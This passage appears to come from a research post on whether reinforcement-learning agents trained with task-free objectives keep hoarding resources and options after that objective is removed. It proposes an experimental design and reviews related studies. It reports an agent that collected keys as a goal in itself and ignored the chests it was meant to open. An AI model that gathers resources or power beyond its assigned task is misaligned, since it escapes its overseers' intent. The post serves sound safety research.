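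The agent had to log in to do its assigned work, so this isn't a case of gathering access for its own sake. The researchers also didn't train any of these agents to seek empowerment. They showed that the method can detect an important gain in control, which would be useful for comparing agents that were trained that way.

### After the objective is gone

A habit could outlast its reward because removing the reward doesn't undo the changes it made to the network. Further training is unlikely to eliminate hoarding if it doesn't lower the agent's return on the task, but it usually does. With a discount factor of 0.99, a ten-step detour to pick up a spare key reduces the value of a later reward by nearly 10%, so training on the task should gradually discourage the detour.

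Thorstad describes an agent from earlier research that learned to open chests with keys. When researchers moved it to environments with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. The case shows that gathering can become a goal in itself, but not that task-free objectives cause this, because the agent had learned from the task reward. Thorstad also doubts that the case is good evidence about more capable systems, since any current language model can explain why ignoring the chests would be a mistake. By contrast, the RND agents trained without a task reward handled objects less once doing so became repetitive, even while the bonus still applied.

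No experiment covered here properly tests whether agents keep gathering resources after the task-free objective is removed. A good test would train three groups of agents with the same algorithm in the same environment: one on the task reward alone, one with a task-free objective added, and one with white-noise rewards added. The white-noise group would show whether any extra randomness has the same effect. The researchers would save agents from each group at equal task scores, remove the extra objective, and record how much food and material and how many keys the agents hold while doing the task.

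Matching the scores matters because a better player usually lives longer and carries more. But a group that learns faster will reach the chosen score with less experience, so the researchers should also compare the groups after equal amounts of training. The test tasks should give no advantage to spare resources. Otherwise, an agent might keep a second key only because the task rewards it.

An agent's options are harder to measure than its inventory. Effective empowerment would miss options that the agent keeps but never uses. One solution is to stop each agent partway through an episode and give its position and possessions to a separate test agent that can pursue many goals. The share of goals that the test agent can still achieve would measure how many options the first agent had kept open. Repeating this test as the original agents continue training on the task alone would show how quickly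 any difference between them fades.

Some existing experiments come fairly close. Lidayan and colleagues compared the empowerment of agents with and without a task reward, but didn't match the agents by score or test them after removing the objective. Schneider and colleagues removed the empowerment reward before their agents learned new goals, but measured how fast the agents learned, not which options they kept. Keller and colleagues switched their Craftax agents to the task reward but gave them a new policy, which removed any habits. They also reported returns but not what the agents carried. Inventories would be easy to record, since Crafter already provides a count of everything the player holds.
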